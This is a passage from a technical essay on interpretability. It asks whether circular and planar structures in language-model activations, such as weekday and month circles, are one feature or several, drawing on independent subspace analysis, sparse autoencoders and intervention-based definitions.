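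These ten elements seem to have preferred positions, unlike elements on an evenly filled circle. Gurnee and colleagues found that dictionaries of different sizes learned elements with very similar ranges, and call this way of dividing the curve "in some sense canonical". They suggest that the start of the line anchors the elements, since a count can't go below zero. A circle has no end point. In this case, larger dictionaries did not cut the curve into ever finer pieces, the outcome that Michaud, Gorton and McGrath feared.

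There was also some splitting of another kind, in which three elements covered roughly the same range of 20 to 45 characters but were most active at different line widths. Because the dictionaries were all trained similarly, their agreement might reflect a bias in the training method as well as a property of the model.

### Does a list of features leave out the order?

Jake Mendel objected that a list of features omits how the features are arranged. He proposed testing whether we understand the features by describing them to someone else in words, including when each one is active, and seeing whether that person could build an activation space that works just as well. If the description lists "Monday", "Tuesday" and so on as seven separate features, the other person could put Tuesday next to Friday, or make all seven directions perpendicular, without contradicting the list. Providing the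 SAE's numerical directions would specify the arrangement, but Mendel thought the test shouldn't allow this, because nobody understands a huge table of numbers.

He had allowed that the description might also include the correlations between features. Adam Scherlis replied that this concedes almost everything, because a full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves. Scherlis is right if correlation means the inner product between directions. On the weekday circle, neighbouring days have an inner product of 0.62, days two apart have −0.22, and days three apart have −0.90. These values determine the heptagon and the order of the days on it, up to a rotation or reflection.

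But correlation can also mean how often features occur together, and in that sense the reply fails for the weekdays. If the seven days are equally common and exclude one another, every pair has the same correlation of −1/6 across the inputs that name a day, so the correlations don't reveal the days' order. For the character-count elements, co-occurrence alone would reveal the order, because neighbours are active together.

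Mendel's point therefore holds for a list of labels but not for an SAE's complete dictionary, which also contains the directions. The dictionary is still harder for a person to use than a short description of the geometry. For the weekdays, the inner products fill a table of 21 numbers, and the phrase "a circle in calendar order" conveys the same information. For a dictionary of 25,000 elements, the table would have about 312 million entries, and Mendel was unsure whether having it would count as understanding.

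### What equal reconstruction leaves undecided

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, question whether any SAE finds canonical units, meaning a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. They combined SAEs of different sizes, which they call stitching, and found that the dictionaries were incomplete. They also trained a second SAE on the dictionary elements of the first. Elements of a large SAE were often combinations of elements from a smaller one, so the larger dictionary's elements were not all indivisible.

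For a tiled plane, though, such a combination is little evidence of which elements are more basic. Tuesday's element, (0.62, 0.78), is 0.62 of one axis plus 0.78 of the other, but each axis can also be written as a combination of two weekday elements. Leask and colleagues suggest either looking for units by other methods or choosing an SAE of a size that suits the task.

If two descriptions reconstruct the same activations equally well, they preserve the same information about where each activation lies. Reconstruction then gives no reason to prefer either one, and we can't determine the number of features by counting the elements in a description. In the table above, descriptions of the same circle in the same network used from two to 24 elements.

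A single group can replace all those elements, but that doesn't show that the plane is one feature. A two-dimensional group would reconstruct the map of latitude and longitude just as accurately, although that plane seems to contain two features.

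## Is there only one way to divide a representation into unsplittable parts?

If the same activations can be divided into unsplittable parts in only one way, those parts have some claim to be discoveries rather than choices made by the researcher. Signal-processing researchers studied this question years before anyone asked it about language models. They found that the division is unique under some conditions and far from unique under others.

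### From separate voices to separate subspaces

Suppose several people talk at once in a room with several microphones, each of which records a different weighted sum of the voices. Independent component analysis (ICA) recovers the voices by looking for combinations of the recordings that are statistically independent. It can't recover how loud each voice was, because doubling a voice and halving its weights gives the same recordings.

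Cardoso (1998), in *Multidimensional independent component analysis*, started from the point that if the scale of a component is arbitrary, ICA identifies a line, or one-dimensional subspace. He then allowed the subspaces to have more dimensions and applied the idea to electrocardiograms. A heart's electrical field changes direction during each beat, so a single line may not capture it. Hyvärinen and Hoyer (2000) used a special case to analyse images. They divided the space into groups of equal size and measured a group's response by the length of the vector inside its subspace, whichever way it pointed.

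Neither approach said how to divide arbitrary data into parts of unknown size. Theis (2006), in *Towards a general independent subspace analysis*, solved this with a definition of irreducibility. A random vector is a list of numbers that vary from case to case, such as the values of a feature. The random vector **Y** is an independent component of **X** if there is an invertible matrix **A** such that

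**X** = **A**(**Y**, **Z**),

with **Y** and **Z** statistically independent. **X** is irreducible if it has no independent component with fewer dimensions than **X** itself. This is close to the separable condition of Engels and colleagues, but their changes of axes can only rotate or reflect the space, while Theis also allows stretching and skewing.

### The uniqueness theorem

By Theis's theorem, **X** can be divided into independent, irreducible parts if it has finite covariance and no Gaussian independent component. Any finite set of activation vectors has finite covariance. The division is unique except for the order of the parts and an invertible linear change of axes inside each part, so the subspaces are fixed. The theorem doesn't require the number of parts or their sizes to be specified beforehand.

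The four seasons at the corners of a square illustrate the theorem. Their two coordinates are independent, and no other pair of axes gives independent coordinates. Every division of the square into independent parts therefore produces the same two coordinates, though perhaps in a different order or on a different scale.

Theis gave only a short sketch of the proof. A follow-up with Harold Gutch, *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility* (2007), said that general uniqueness had been an open question and named irreducibility as the key condition. *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces* (Gutch and Theis, 2012) explains that the theorem needs this condition because one could otherwise always leave **X** whole and call it independent of "the empty rest".

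A short calculation shows why the theorem holds for two one-dimensional parts. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) gives the proof it follows, for ordinary ICA. Suppose s₁ and s₂ are independent with smooth densities. Their joint density is a product, so its logarithm is a sum, g₁(s₁) + g₂(s₂). We can rescale the data so both coordinates have variance 1. Any other independent coordinates with variance 1 must also be uncorrelated, so they can differ from s₁ and s₂ only by a rotation or reflection.

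Now turn the axes by an angle θ to get new coordinates u and v. If these are independent too, the log-density is also a sum of one function of u and another of v, so its mixed second derivative must be zero everywhere. The chain rule gives

∂² log p / ∂u ∂v = sin θ cos θ [g₂″(s₂) − g₁″(s₁)].

The factor sin θ cos θ is zero only if the turn is a multiple of 90 degrees, which just swaps the axes or reverses their signs. At any other angle, g₁″(s₁) must equal g₂″(s₂) for every combination of s₁ and s₂. Since s₁ can change while s₂ stays the same, both second derivatives must be constant. A log-density with a constant second derivative is a parabola, and the only such distribution is the Gaussian.

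The argument also works for parts with several dimensions. A second division could mix two parts only if their second derivatives matched, after a change of axes, at every pair of points. Both parts would then have to be Gaussian, as before. Theis's own proof uses characteristic functions, which exist for every distribution, so it also covers features that take only a few exact values.

The division into unsplittable parts is also unique under the narrower definition, which permits only rotations. If the representation has no Gaussian component, any division by rotation is a grouping of the parts that Theis's theorem identifies. Parts whose subspaces are not perpendicular must stay in the same group, so only one finest grouping is possible.

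### The Gaussian exception

A round Gaussian cloud is separable at every angle, so the test can show that the plane contains two features but not which two. A program that tries 1,000 angles will report the one that scores lowest, and that angle could be different in a fresh sample of the same data.

An oval Gaussian has the same problem if stretching is allowed, because we can stretch it into a round one and then choose any axes. If only rotations are allowed, the oval's long and short axes are the only independent pair. But principal component analysis gives the same axes from variance alone, so their independence is no further evidence that they are the right ones.

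Theis deals with this by keeping all the Gaussian dimensions together. The data split into a non-Gaussian part, with as few dimensions as possible, and a Gaussian remainder, and these two subspaces are unique. The non-Gaussian part can then be divided into unsplittable parts in only one way, while the axes inside the Gaussian part remain arbitrary.

Gaussian planes could easily arise in a neural network. Sums of many independent quantities tend towards a Gaussian distribution, so a plane that picks up a little interference from hundreds of unrelated features may look like a round Gaussian cloud. The test would then count these hundreds of small contributions as two features.

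### More features than dimensions

Because **A** is invertible, the dimensions of the parts must add up to the dimension of the space. Superposition violates this implicit assumption, since a network that uses it stores more features than it has dimensions.

Suppose three features share a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart. All three are always active, and their strengths vary continuously and independently, with none of them Gaussian. Any coordinate on the plane depends on at least two of the features, because at most one can be perpendicular to the coordinate's axis. Any two coordinates therefore have at least one feature in common. Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s that two weighted sums of independent quantities can be independent only if every quantity that enters both is Gaussian. Since the shared feature isn't Gaussian, the two coordinates are dependent whatever axes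 we choose.

No line contains a positive share of the points, so the plane also fails the mixture condition. Under the exact definition, these three unrelated features form one irreducible two-dimensional feature. But if the features were usually absent, as the superposition hypothesis assumes, often only one would be active. The points where only one is active would lie on that feature's line and make the plane a mixture.

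The theorem still holds, because the plane has only one division into independent parts. That division has a single part, the whole plane, which isn't one of the features the network stored.

### Approximate independence

The division is also unique only if the parts are exactly independent. Theis warns that a division into groups that are only "as independent as possible" can't be unique and depends on the measure and the algorithm. The separability index has this problem because it is calculated from the least dependent axes, even where no independent ones exist. On the weekday heptagon, the minimum of 1.95 bits occurs whenever one axis passes through a day, so seven pairs of axes tie for the best split.

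Theis demonstrated the effect by mixing a two-dimensional irreducible part with a one-dimensional one and running three standard ICA algorithms, which look only for one-dimensional parts. None recovered the original mixing matrix in any of 100 runs, but two of the three found the correct subspaces. This suggests that a method can find the correct subspaces even when the axes it returns within them are meaningless.

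Theis also built an algorithm that finds the sizes of the parts. It uses statistics that are zero between independent groups, and rearranges the axes until the non-zero entries form blocks. In a noisy 40-dimensional test of the rearranging step, it correctly found ten blocks of one to six dimensions. But with noise, no entry is exactly zero, so someone has to choose a threshold below which an entry counts as zero, a choice Theis calls "non-trivial".

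### Mixtures have no such theorem

The uniqueness theorem covers only the independence half of Engels and colleagues' definition, not the mixture half. There can be many different ways to divide a representation into mixtures.

On the weekday heptagon, a line passes through any two days, so we can sort the seven days into three pairs and a single day, and treat each pair as a one-dimensional feature. There are 105 ways to do this. Monday could share a feature with Tuesday or with Friday, for example, and the definition gives no basis for choosing between them.

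The two conditions can also divide the same feature in incompatible ways. The square of seasons is reducible under both, but independence splits it into two coordinates that are both active in every season, while the mixture condition splits it into two lines that are never active together. One line could contain spring and summer and the other autumn and winter, or the lines could be the two diagonals.

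Mixtures can have a unique division if the values spread out continuously. Suppose each weekday occupies a thin spoke, with a range of intensities along it. Only the seven lines through the spokes contain a positive share of the values, so every researcher would find the same seven. But real activations scatter to either side of the spokes, so researchers must again choose how wide a band to use.

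### The ring in polar coordinates

Every change of axes so far has been linear, and a ring is an example where this restriction matters. Suppose the ring's points have radii between 0.9 and 1.1, their angles are spread evenly, and radius and angle are independent.

No pair of straight axes makes the ring's coordinates independent. The ring contains the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), so each coordinate can be zero. If the coordinates were independent, both could be zero together, and there would be points in the hole near (0, 0). The same argument rules out every other pair of axes, including skewed ones, because each coordinate is zero somewhere on the ring. The Gaussian is the only round cloud that splits along straight axes.

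In polar coordinates, the ring splits into radius and angle. If the ring represents the days of the week, the angle gives the day and the radius gives how strongly that day is present. The same points therefore count as one irreducible two-dimensional feature if only linear changes of coordinates are allowed, but as two independent one-dimensional features if polar coordinates are also allowed.

The polar description has some merit, because intensity and weekday are different pieces of information and a later layer might need only one of them. But it seems more sensible to treat intensity as an aspect of a feature than as a separate feature, because separating them on these grounds would also split features that everyone regards as single. Suppose a one-dimensional feature takes values from −3 to 3, with positive and negative values equally common at every size. Its size and sign are then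 independent, so it would count as two features. The angle also depends on the radius, since a point at the centre has no angle and represents no day.

### Curved coordinates can always be independent

Independence alone does not determine a unique division if the coordinates can be curved in any way. Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed in *Nonlinear independent component analysis* (1999) that without limits on the allowed functions, there are always infinitely many sets of independent coordinates.

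Children's growth charts use the basic construction. Height depends on age, but a child's height percentile among children of the same age doesn't. Age and this percentile are therefore independent, and together they contain the same information as age and height. But we could instead keep height and replace age with its percentile among children of that height. This gives another independent pair, in which height is one of the two parts and age isn't.

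In symbols, the construction keeps x₁ and replaces x₂ with

z = P(x₂′ < x₂ | x₁),

where x₂′ stands for the second coordinate of another case with the same x₁. For continuous data, z is spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the value of x₁, so the two are independent. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls the result an "absurd case", since any observed variable could count as an independent component. One can also transform x₁ first, so almost any function of the data could take its place.

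The construction also works on the ring. We could describe each point by its horizontal position and its vertical rank among the points directly above and below it. These coordinates are just as independent as radius and angle, so independence can't be the reason to prefer polar coordinates.

Locatello and colleagues (2019) used a variation that Hyvärinen and colleagues trace back to the same idea. It extends the Gaussian exception to every continuous distribution. We start with two independent quantities and replace each value with the point at the same percentile of a standard Gaussian. This gives a round Gaussian cloud, which we can rotate by any angle before converting each coordinate back to the value at the same percentile of its original distribution. For example, a case at the 84th percentile on both quantities becomes (1, 1), and a 45-degree rotation moves it to (1.41, 0), or the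 92nd and 50th percentiles. Each new quantity is a mixture of both old ones, but the new quantities are also independent and have exactly the same distributions, so nothing in the data distinguishes the original pair.

Features with a few exact values are an exception, but not a helpful one. No function can split seven equally common days into two independent parts, for the same reason that no rotation can. But twelve equally common months can be split into the quarter and the position within the quarter, or into the row and column of any other arrangement that fills a three-by-four grid. A test that allowed every function would count the days as one feature and the months as several, only because there are seven days and twelve months.

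Jutten, Karhunen and colleagues (2003), in *Separation methods for nonlinear mixtures*, distinguish finding some set of independent coordinates from recovering the sources that produced the data. The two goals coincide in the linear case. With nonlinear functions, it is always possible to find independent coordinates, but doing so may not help recover the sources.

Several kinds of extra information can make the answer unique again:

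- **Limits on the functions.** Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved uniqueness up to a rotation in two dimensions for conformal maps, which preserve angles locally, under some further assumptions. The step from log-radius and angle to a point in the plane is conformal, so the polar description has a better claim than the ranks do, if the other assumptions hold.
- **A known form of distortion.** Jutten and colleagues describe a uniqueness result for bounded sources that pass through a linear mixture and then a separate invertible distortion of each output. A layer of a neural network has a similar form, although ReLU is not invertible.
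- **Order in time.** Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs for sources that evolve over time. Such sources have to be independent across time lags as well as at each moment, which rules out many false solutions. The proofs still leave each source open to a nonlinear change of scale.

Activations at successive positions in a text also form a sequence, so the last approach might be adaptable to language models. But it would require the underlying variables to be independent of one another over time, which is hard to assume for the contents of a text.

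### A network with known factors

Shai and colleagues, by contrast, knew the true division of the data in their experiment with five hidden processes, or factors, so they could check whether a transformer found it.

Three of the five factors had three hidden states each. An ideal observer's belief about such a factor is a set of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it varies in two dimensions. The other two factors followed rules borrowed from quantum physics, and their predictions also varied in two dimensions. Representing the five factors separately therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while representing them jointly takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Each of the 432 tokens had five components, but the token's number didn't reveal this.

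After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the activations, compared with a prediction of 10 for separate representations and 135 for a joint one. The main model had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint representation. But models with 480 dimensions also kept the factors separate, so lack of space can't be the whole explanation.

A count of dimensions doesn't show which ones belong to which factor. To find out, the researchers varied the outputs of one factor while holding the other four fixed, and applied principal component analysis to the resulting changes. The five factors needed a total of 14 dimensions when measured separately but 12 when measured together, so their subspaces overlapped slightly. The two quantum-like factors needed up to four dimensions each, rather than the predicted two. In every case, though, the first two components accounted for most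 of the variation, and these pairs became nearly perpendicular to one another during training.

The separation began before the first layer. The model's table of token vectors had about 12 important directions, as expected if the model stored each token's five components separately. Three of the components are choices among three symbols, which take two dimensions each, and the other two are choices among four symbols, which take three dimensions each (3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12).

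### When the factors depend on one another

Shai and colleagues also linked the factors in a chain, so that each one's behaviour depended on the outputs of those before it. The model again used about ten dimensions, and a linear read-out recovered its beliefs about each factor.

For a given sequence of tokens, knowing the hidden state of one factor in this chain would not help an observer predict the hidden state of another, so a model can track the factors separately without losing accuracy. But across many sequences, beliefs about different factors vary together, because earlier factors influence later ones. Theis's theorem and the separable condition both concern this dependence across sequences. Under either one, the linked factors could therefore count as one large irreducible part, even though the network could represent them separately.

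In another experiment, separate representations did lose information. The researchers replaced tokens with random ones with some probability ε. A replacement corrupts the information about all five factors at once, and the observer doesn't know when this happens. Uncertainty about one factor therefore becomes linked to uncertainty about the others, and separate representations don't preserve these links.

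Even so, at every noise level up to ε = 0.5, the activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With ε at 0.05 or below, they stayed close to ten. With more noise, they gradually spread into more dimensions, though at ε = 0.2 they were still much closer to the separate representation than to the joint one. Simple recurrent networks also tended towards separate representations, but less sharply. In one with 64 dimensions, about 16 accounted for 95% of the variation.

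This is good evidence that training favours dividing a representation into parts, even when the division doesn't quite fit the data. It also shows that the number of dimensions in use can change during training while the process generating the data stays the same.

### When nobody knows the factors

Each step of this analysis relied on knowing the factors. The researchers fitted the linear read-outs to beliefs they had calculated from the true processes, and they had to vary one process at a time to test for separate subspaces. Nobody can do this for a language model trained on ordinary text, because nobody has a list of the processes that generated the text. Shai and colleagues acknowledge that finding such subspaces without labels will require new tools.

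For the fully independent factors, Theis's theorem suggests that an ideal method should recover the same subspaces from the activations alone, as long as the activations are a linear function of the beliefs about each factor and no factor's beliefs split further. These beliefs lie within a triangle or a disc, so they can't contain a Gaussian component. The method would have to compare activations at the same position in the sequence. Beliefs about all the factors start out vague and sharpen as more tokens arrive, so pooling the positions would make the factors look dependent.

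In ordinary text, however, a passage's language, topic and level of formality are all related, so an exact test of independence might find no split at all. An approximate test will find one, but the number of parts depends on how much dependence the test allows, just as it depends on the merging threshold in Huang and Hahn's method.

Shai and colleagues think the pressure to divide representations is even stronger in large models, because the number of dimensions saved grows exponentially with the number of factors. This is plausible, and it would give researchers a reason to expect separate subspaces in a language model. But they still wouldn't know where one subspace ends and the next begins, since the experiments with linked factors suggest that the network's division need not follow statistical independence.

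## Does the verdict change with the axes, the measure of distance or the data?

The uniqueness theorem takes the cloud of points and the set of allowed axes as given. In practice, researchers choose which inputs to run through the network, which axes to consider, and how to measure distance. The measure of distance determines what counts as a rotation. Each of these choices can change whether the same subspace looks like one feature or two.

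### Two independent facts at 60 degrees

Suppose a network records whether a text is in French and whether it is a question. The two facts are independent and each is true half the time. The network stores them along directions 60 degrees apart, (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87), with a strength of 1 for yes and −1 for no. The four combinations lie at (1.5, 0.87), (0.5, −0.87), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−1.5, −0.87), the corners of a rhombus.

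Specifying a corner takes 2 bits. If the axes run along the diagonals, two corners share a value on each axis, so each coordinate has 1.5 bits of entropy and the mutual information is 1.5 + 1.5 − 2 = 1 bit. If one axis is at right angles to a side, that coordinate takes only two values (1 bit) but the other takes four (2 bits), so the mutual information is again 1 bit. All other angles give 2 bits. The separability index is therefore 1 bit, even though the two facts are independent.

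The index misses the split because it tests only perpendicular axes. The variance of the rhombus is 1.5 along its long diagonal and 0.5 along its short one. Whitening divides the coordinate along each diagonal by its standard deviation, which gives the cloud the same variance in every direction. The diagonals become equal in length, so the rhombus becomes a square and the index falls to zero. The program that Engels and colleagues used instead rescales the whole cloud by a single number, which leaves its shape unchanged.

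The mixture index doesn't have this problem. However we stretch the plane, some band still holds exactly the same points, because a band's width scales with the points' typical distance from the line. The rhombus and the square both score 0.5.

### How much freedom the network leaves

Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, argues that a network's outputs don't determine which distances to use. Replacing an activation vector **h** with **Dh**, and the next layer's weights **W** with **WD**⁻¹, leaves the product **Wh** unchanged for any invertible matrix **D**. This is a gauge freedom, a term from physics for a change of description that has no observable effect. A suitable **D** would turn the rhombus into a square without changing any of the network's predictions.

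Cain made such changes in two small image classifiers. In one trained on handwritten digits, the outputs changed by at most 0.000015, while the cosine similarity between two activation vectors changed by 0.13 on average. In the other, a matrix that stretched some directions 20 times as much as others changed the nearest neighbour of 37% of the images. These experiments show that a network's predictions don't determine the distances between its activations, but not that training sets those distances at random, because Cain inserted the matrices after training. Yao and colleagues accept that the geometry of one trained network is a fact about that network, but they say researchers must show that it recurs across training runs before making more general claims.

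Transformers also allow fewer changes of axes than Cain's classifiers. Llama and Mistral models rescale the residual-stream vector to a standard length before each layer reads it. Rotations don't change the length, but stretching usually does, so the surrounding weights can exactly undo only rotations and reflections. This gives Engels and colleagues a good reason to allow only rotations in the residual stream.

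However, the reason is weak for a small subspace. Suppose a plane accounts for 1% of a vector's squared length. Doubling one of the plane's axes adds at most 3% to that squared length, so later layers would receive everything else at most about 1.5% weaker. The model's behavior would hardly change, but the stretch could turn a square into a rhombus.

The choice of axes is much freer inside an attention head. The head compares a query vector with key vectors by their inner products. Yao and colleagues point out that these inner products stay the same if we multiply the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose. A test that allows only rotations could therefore give different answers for two sets of weights that compute the same function. Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, reduces this freedom but still allows some stretching.

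Researchers could make the separability index immune to stretching in two ways. They could whiten the cloud before testing it, or they could search over all pairs of axes, including skewed ones, as Theis's definition does. Both methods give the rhombus an index of zero, but they disagree about the days and months:

| Shape | Whiten, then rotate | Allow skewed axes |
|---|---|---|
| Rhombus | 0 | 0 |
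| Heptagon | 1.950 | 1.093 |
| Dodecagon | 1.585 | 1.585 |

The heptagon already has equal variance in every direction, so whitening doesn't change its shape. With skewed axes, we can use two of its lines of symmetry, such as those through Monday and Tuesday. Each coordinate then has 1.950 bits of entropy, and the mutual information is 1.950 + 1.950 − 2.807 = 1.093 bits. Skewed axes don't help with the dodecagon because its best lines of symmetry are already perpendicular. So the week is harder to split than the year after whitening, but easier with skewed axes. Neither result depends on how the network stretches the plane.

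### A measure of distance from the vocabulary

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, propose taking the measure of distance from the model's output vocabulary. A language model turns a context *x* into a vector λ(x), and it has another vector γ(y) for each possible next word *y*. It predicts

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y)).

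We can multiply all the word vectors by an invertible matrix and adjust the context vectors to keep every prediction the same. This can change the angle between two concepts, so training on predictions alone doesn't determine that angle.

To choose among the possible angles, Park and colleagues add a requirement: concepts that can vary freely of each other should be perpendicular. English versus French and male versus female meet this condition, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* presents perpendicularity as a property to build into the inner product, not something discovered about the model. Park and colleagues then assume that, for a word drawn at random from the vocabulary, one such concept tells us little about the other. This leads them to the inner product

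⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v,

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors, with every word counted equally. Using it is equivalent to whitening the vocabulary and then measuring ordinary angles.

The requirement leaves one free number per dimension, and Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these numbers. This matters little for separability because, if their assumptions hold, the free numbers only set the scale along each concept's direction, and two independent concepts form a rectangle whatever the scales are. It matters more for a circle, because changing the scales could turn it into an ellipse.

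In Llama 2, most of the 27 concepts they tested were nearly perpendicular to each other under this inner product. They could also steer the model selectively. Adding the male-to-female direction made "queen" more likely relative to "king", but didn't make "King" more likely relative to "king".

However, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, found that whitening makes almost everything nearly perpendicular, including joy and sadness, categories filled with random objects, and even an untrained model's word vectors. In the 2,048 dimensions of the model they studied, random vectors typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02, positive or negative. The steering result is not independent evidence either. Adding the male-to-female direction to the context vector changes the log-odds of "King" against "king" in proportion to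 the inner product between the two concepts, so selective steering is another measurement of the same near-zero inner product.

Park and colleagues' proposal is principled in that they derive the formula for their inner product from stated requirements. But finding that two concepts are nearly perpendicular under that formula is poor evidence that they are separate features. The derivation also covers only the model's last step, while the circles of days and months came from middle layers.

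### When the neurons supply the axes

A rotation test treats every choice of perpendicular axes alike, which makes sense in the residual stream but less so inside an MLP layer, where a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the vector by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The rotation therefore changes what the layer computes instead of just describing the same computation in different axes.

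| Where researchers read the vector | Changes that leave the outputs the same |
|---|---|
| Residual stream, with length normalisation | Rotations and reflections |
| Queries and keys of an attention head | Any invertible matrix (fewer with rotary encoding) |
| ReLU neurons | Reordering neurons, or scaling each by a positive number |

The choice of axes can reverse the verdict. Suppose two neurons represent the seasons, with spring at (2, 1), summer at (1, 2), autumn at (0, 1) and winter at (1, 0). The outputs of the two neurons share 1 bit of mutual information, so neither neuron is an independent feature. But the points form a square whose sides are at 45 degrees to the neuron axes, and the coordinates along those sides share no mutual information. A test that allows rotation therefore finds two features, each spread over both neurons. *Superposition Is Not Just Neuron Polysemanticity*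 gives this kind of misalignment as one reason a neuron can respond to unrelated concepts even when there are no more features than neurons.

Whether to prefer the neurons' axes depends partly on whether single neurons do anything recognisable. Several studies from late 2026 suggest that they do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata treated the positive and negative activations of each neuron in the language model Qwen3-32B separately, and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job. The figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Deciding whether these belong to the same job is much the same problem as counting features in a plane.

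Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B responds both to a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and to the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely, which links two inputs that seem unrelated. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. These findings about output are stronger evidence for treating neurons as units than a list of the inputs that activate them, because they show what the neurons do.

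Sparsity is also a reason to prefer the neurons' axes, because rotation tends to destroy it. Rotating the vector (1, 0) by 45 degrees gives it two active entries instead of one. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the specialised sub-networks of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. But the blogger inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured 23 open models and found this result unusually sparse. For the same rise in loss, the Gemma 3 models had to keep between 21.5% and 37.9% of their neurons. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, even though they kept more neurons in total.

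The most direct check is to compare neurons with other axes for the same activations. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* did this for AlexNet, an early image classifier, and found that explanations based on principal components were more complete and easier to understand than those based on neurons. So neurons aren't necessarily the best axes for explaining a layer's computation, even though the layer's nonlinearity gives them a special role in it.

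These results apply less directly to the weekday circle, which researchers found in the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap report that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, so neurons might supply preferred directions there too. But Llama-3.1-8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons writing to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so their outputs are more like a sparse autoencoder's dictionary than a single set of axes. Counting the neurons that make up a circle would not show whether it is one feature.

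### Latitude and longitude

Engels and colleagues didn't test their example of a separable feature, the latitude and longitude of place names. A rough check is to sort the capitals of the 193 UN member states by position.

| Longitude | South of the equator | 0–35° north | Above 35° north | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130° W – 30° W (the Americas) | 8 | 25 | 2 | 35 |
| 30° W – 60° E (Europe, Africa, the Middle East) | 20 | 44 | 52 | 116 |
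| The rest (most of Asia, the Pacific) | 12 | 21 | 9 | 42 |

The two coordinates are not independent. Only 6% of the capitals in the Americas lie above 35 degrees north, compared with 45% of those in the middle band. This is because Europe has many small countries at latitudes where North America has two large ones.

The dependence is weak at this resolution, however, with a mutual information of about 0.10 bits in the table, some of which is due to the small sample. Finer bands would reveal more dependence, but measuring it reliably would require a longer list of places. With exact positions, no finite list of real places could pass the strict test on any axes, because the places would have to form a rectangular grid. The standard example of a separable feature therefore doesn't meet the definition it is used to illustrate, though it may well receive a low separability index.

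The axes found by a rotation test depend on the list of places as much as on the coastline. Italy runs from north-west to south-east, so its more southerly cities tend to lie further east. With a list of Italian cities, the test would tend to give axes along and across the peninsula instead of latitude and longitude. A list of places worldwide would give different axes, even though the network's map was the same.

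### Changing the prompts

A more drastic change is to leave some values out. The twelve months on a dodecagon have a separability index of 1.585 bits. Suppose the data are quarterly financial reports in which the only months are March, June, September and December. These four are a quarter-turn apart, so they form a square, and if they are equally common the index is zero. The circle of months now counts as two independent features, although the network and its positions for the months haven't changed.

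The rule for when a feature counts as active can have a similar effect. Suppose 60% of the points in a weekday cluster come from other words that activate it faintly, so their distance from the centre is at most 4% of the ring's radius. The other 40% are evenly divided among the seven days. A thin band through the centre and Monday then contains about 66% of the points, and the cluster looks like a mixture. Raising the threshold enough to exclude the faint activations lowers the mixture index to 2/7, or 29%, the value for a clean heptagon.

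Leaving out inactive inputs can also make independent features look dependent. Suppose two independent features have perpendicular directions and varying strengths, and each is active on 10% of inputs. Over all inputs, their mutual information is zero. But Engels and colleagues' definition excludes the 81% of inputs on which neither is active. On the remaining inputs, if one feature is absent, the other must be present, so the separability index rises to 0.75 bits. The mixture index would still suggest a split, since 47% of these points lie on each axis, but that is because the features seldom occur together, not because they are independent.

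Training text is a natural choice of data for explaining why a network learned a particular arrangement, but it is less suitable for predicting how the network will behave in new situations. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) gives such prediction as one reason to study a network's internals. Park and colleagues sample words evenly from the vocabulary, because concepts that can vary independently may still be correlated in ordinary text. If French texts were mostly about men, for instance, a test on ordinary text would find that language and gender depend on each other.

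Checking which combinations are possible may be more robust than measuring how common they are. As long as all twelve months appear in the data, their dodecagon doesn't form the grid that independence requires, however often each month occurs. The square of seasons does form a grid, even if spring is twice as common as the other seasons. A researcher would have to include rare combinations on purpose, such as a ship in the far South Pacific to fill a gap in a map of cities. But the list of possible combinations depends on what the researcher thinks to try, and noisy activations require another threshold for deciding whether a combination has occurred.

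## Does the network use the subspace as one unit?

Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are "purely statistical and not intervention based". The definitions describe how activation vectors are distributed, but two networks with identical distributions could use the vectors differently. One network might add days by rotating the weekday circle, while another might look up each day in a table. Researchers have to change the activations and watch what the model does to tell these apart.

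### A definition based on the model's answers

An appendix to their paper gives an alternative definition of reducibility, based on computation. It starts from a fixed set of prompts and a rule h that reads an answer from the model's output, such as the most likely weekday. Let **x** and **x**′ be the activation vectors for two of these prompts at the same layer and position. M is the rest of the model, and P is the projection onto some subspace. The subspace is a representation space if, for every pair of prompts,

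h(M(**x** − P**x** + P**x**′)) = h(M(**x**′)).

A subspace is a representation space if copying just that part of the second prompt's activation into the first prompt's is enough to produce the second prompt's answer. The whole activation space always qualifies, so the definition calls a representation space minimal if no other has fewer dimensions.

A representation space is reducible in this sense if it splits into two perpendicular representation spaces, with projections P₁ and P₂, such that

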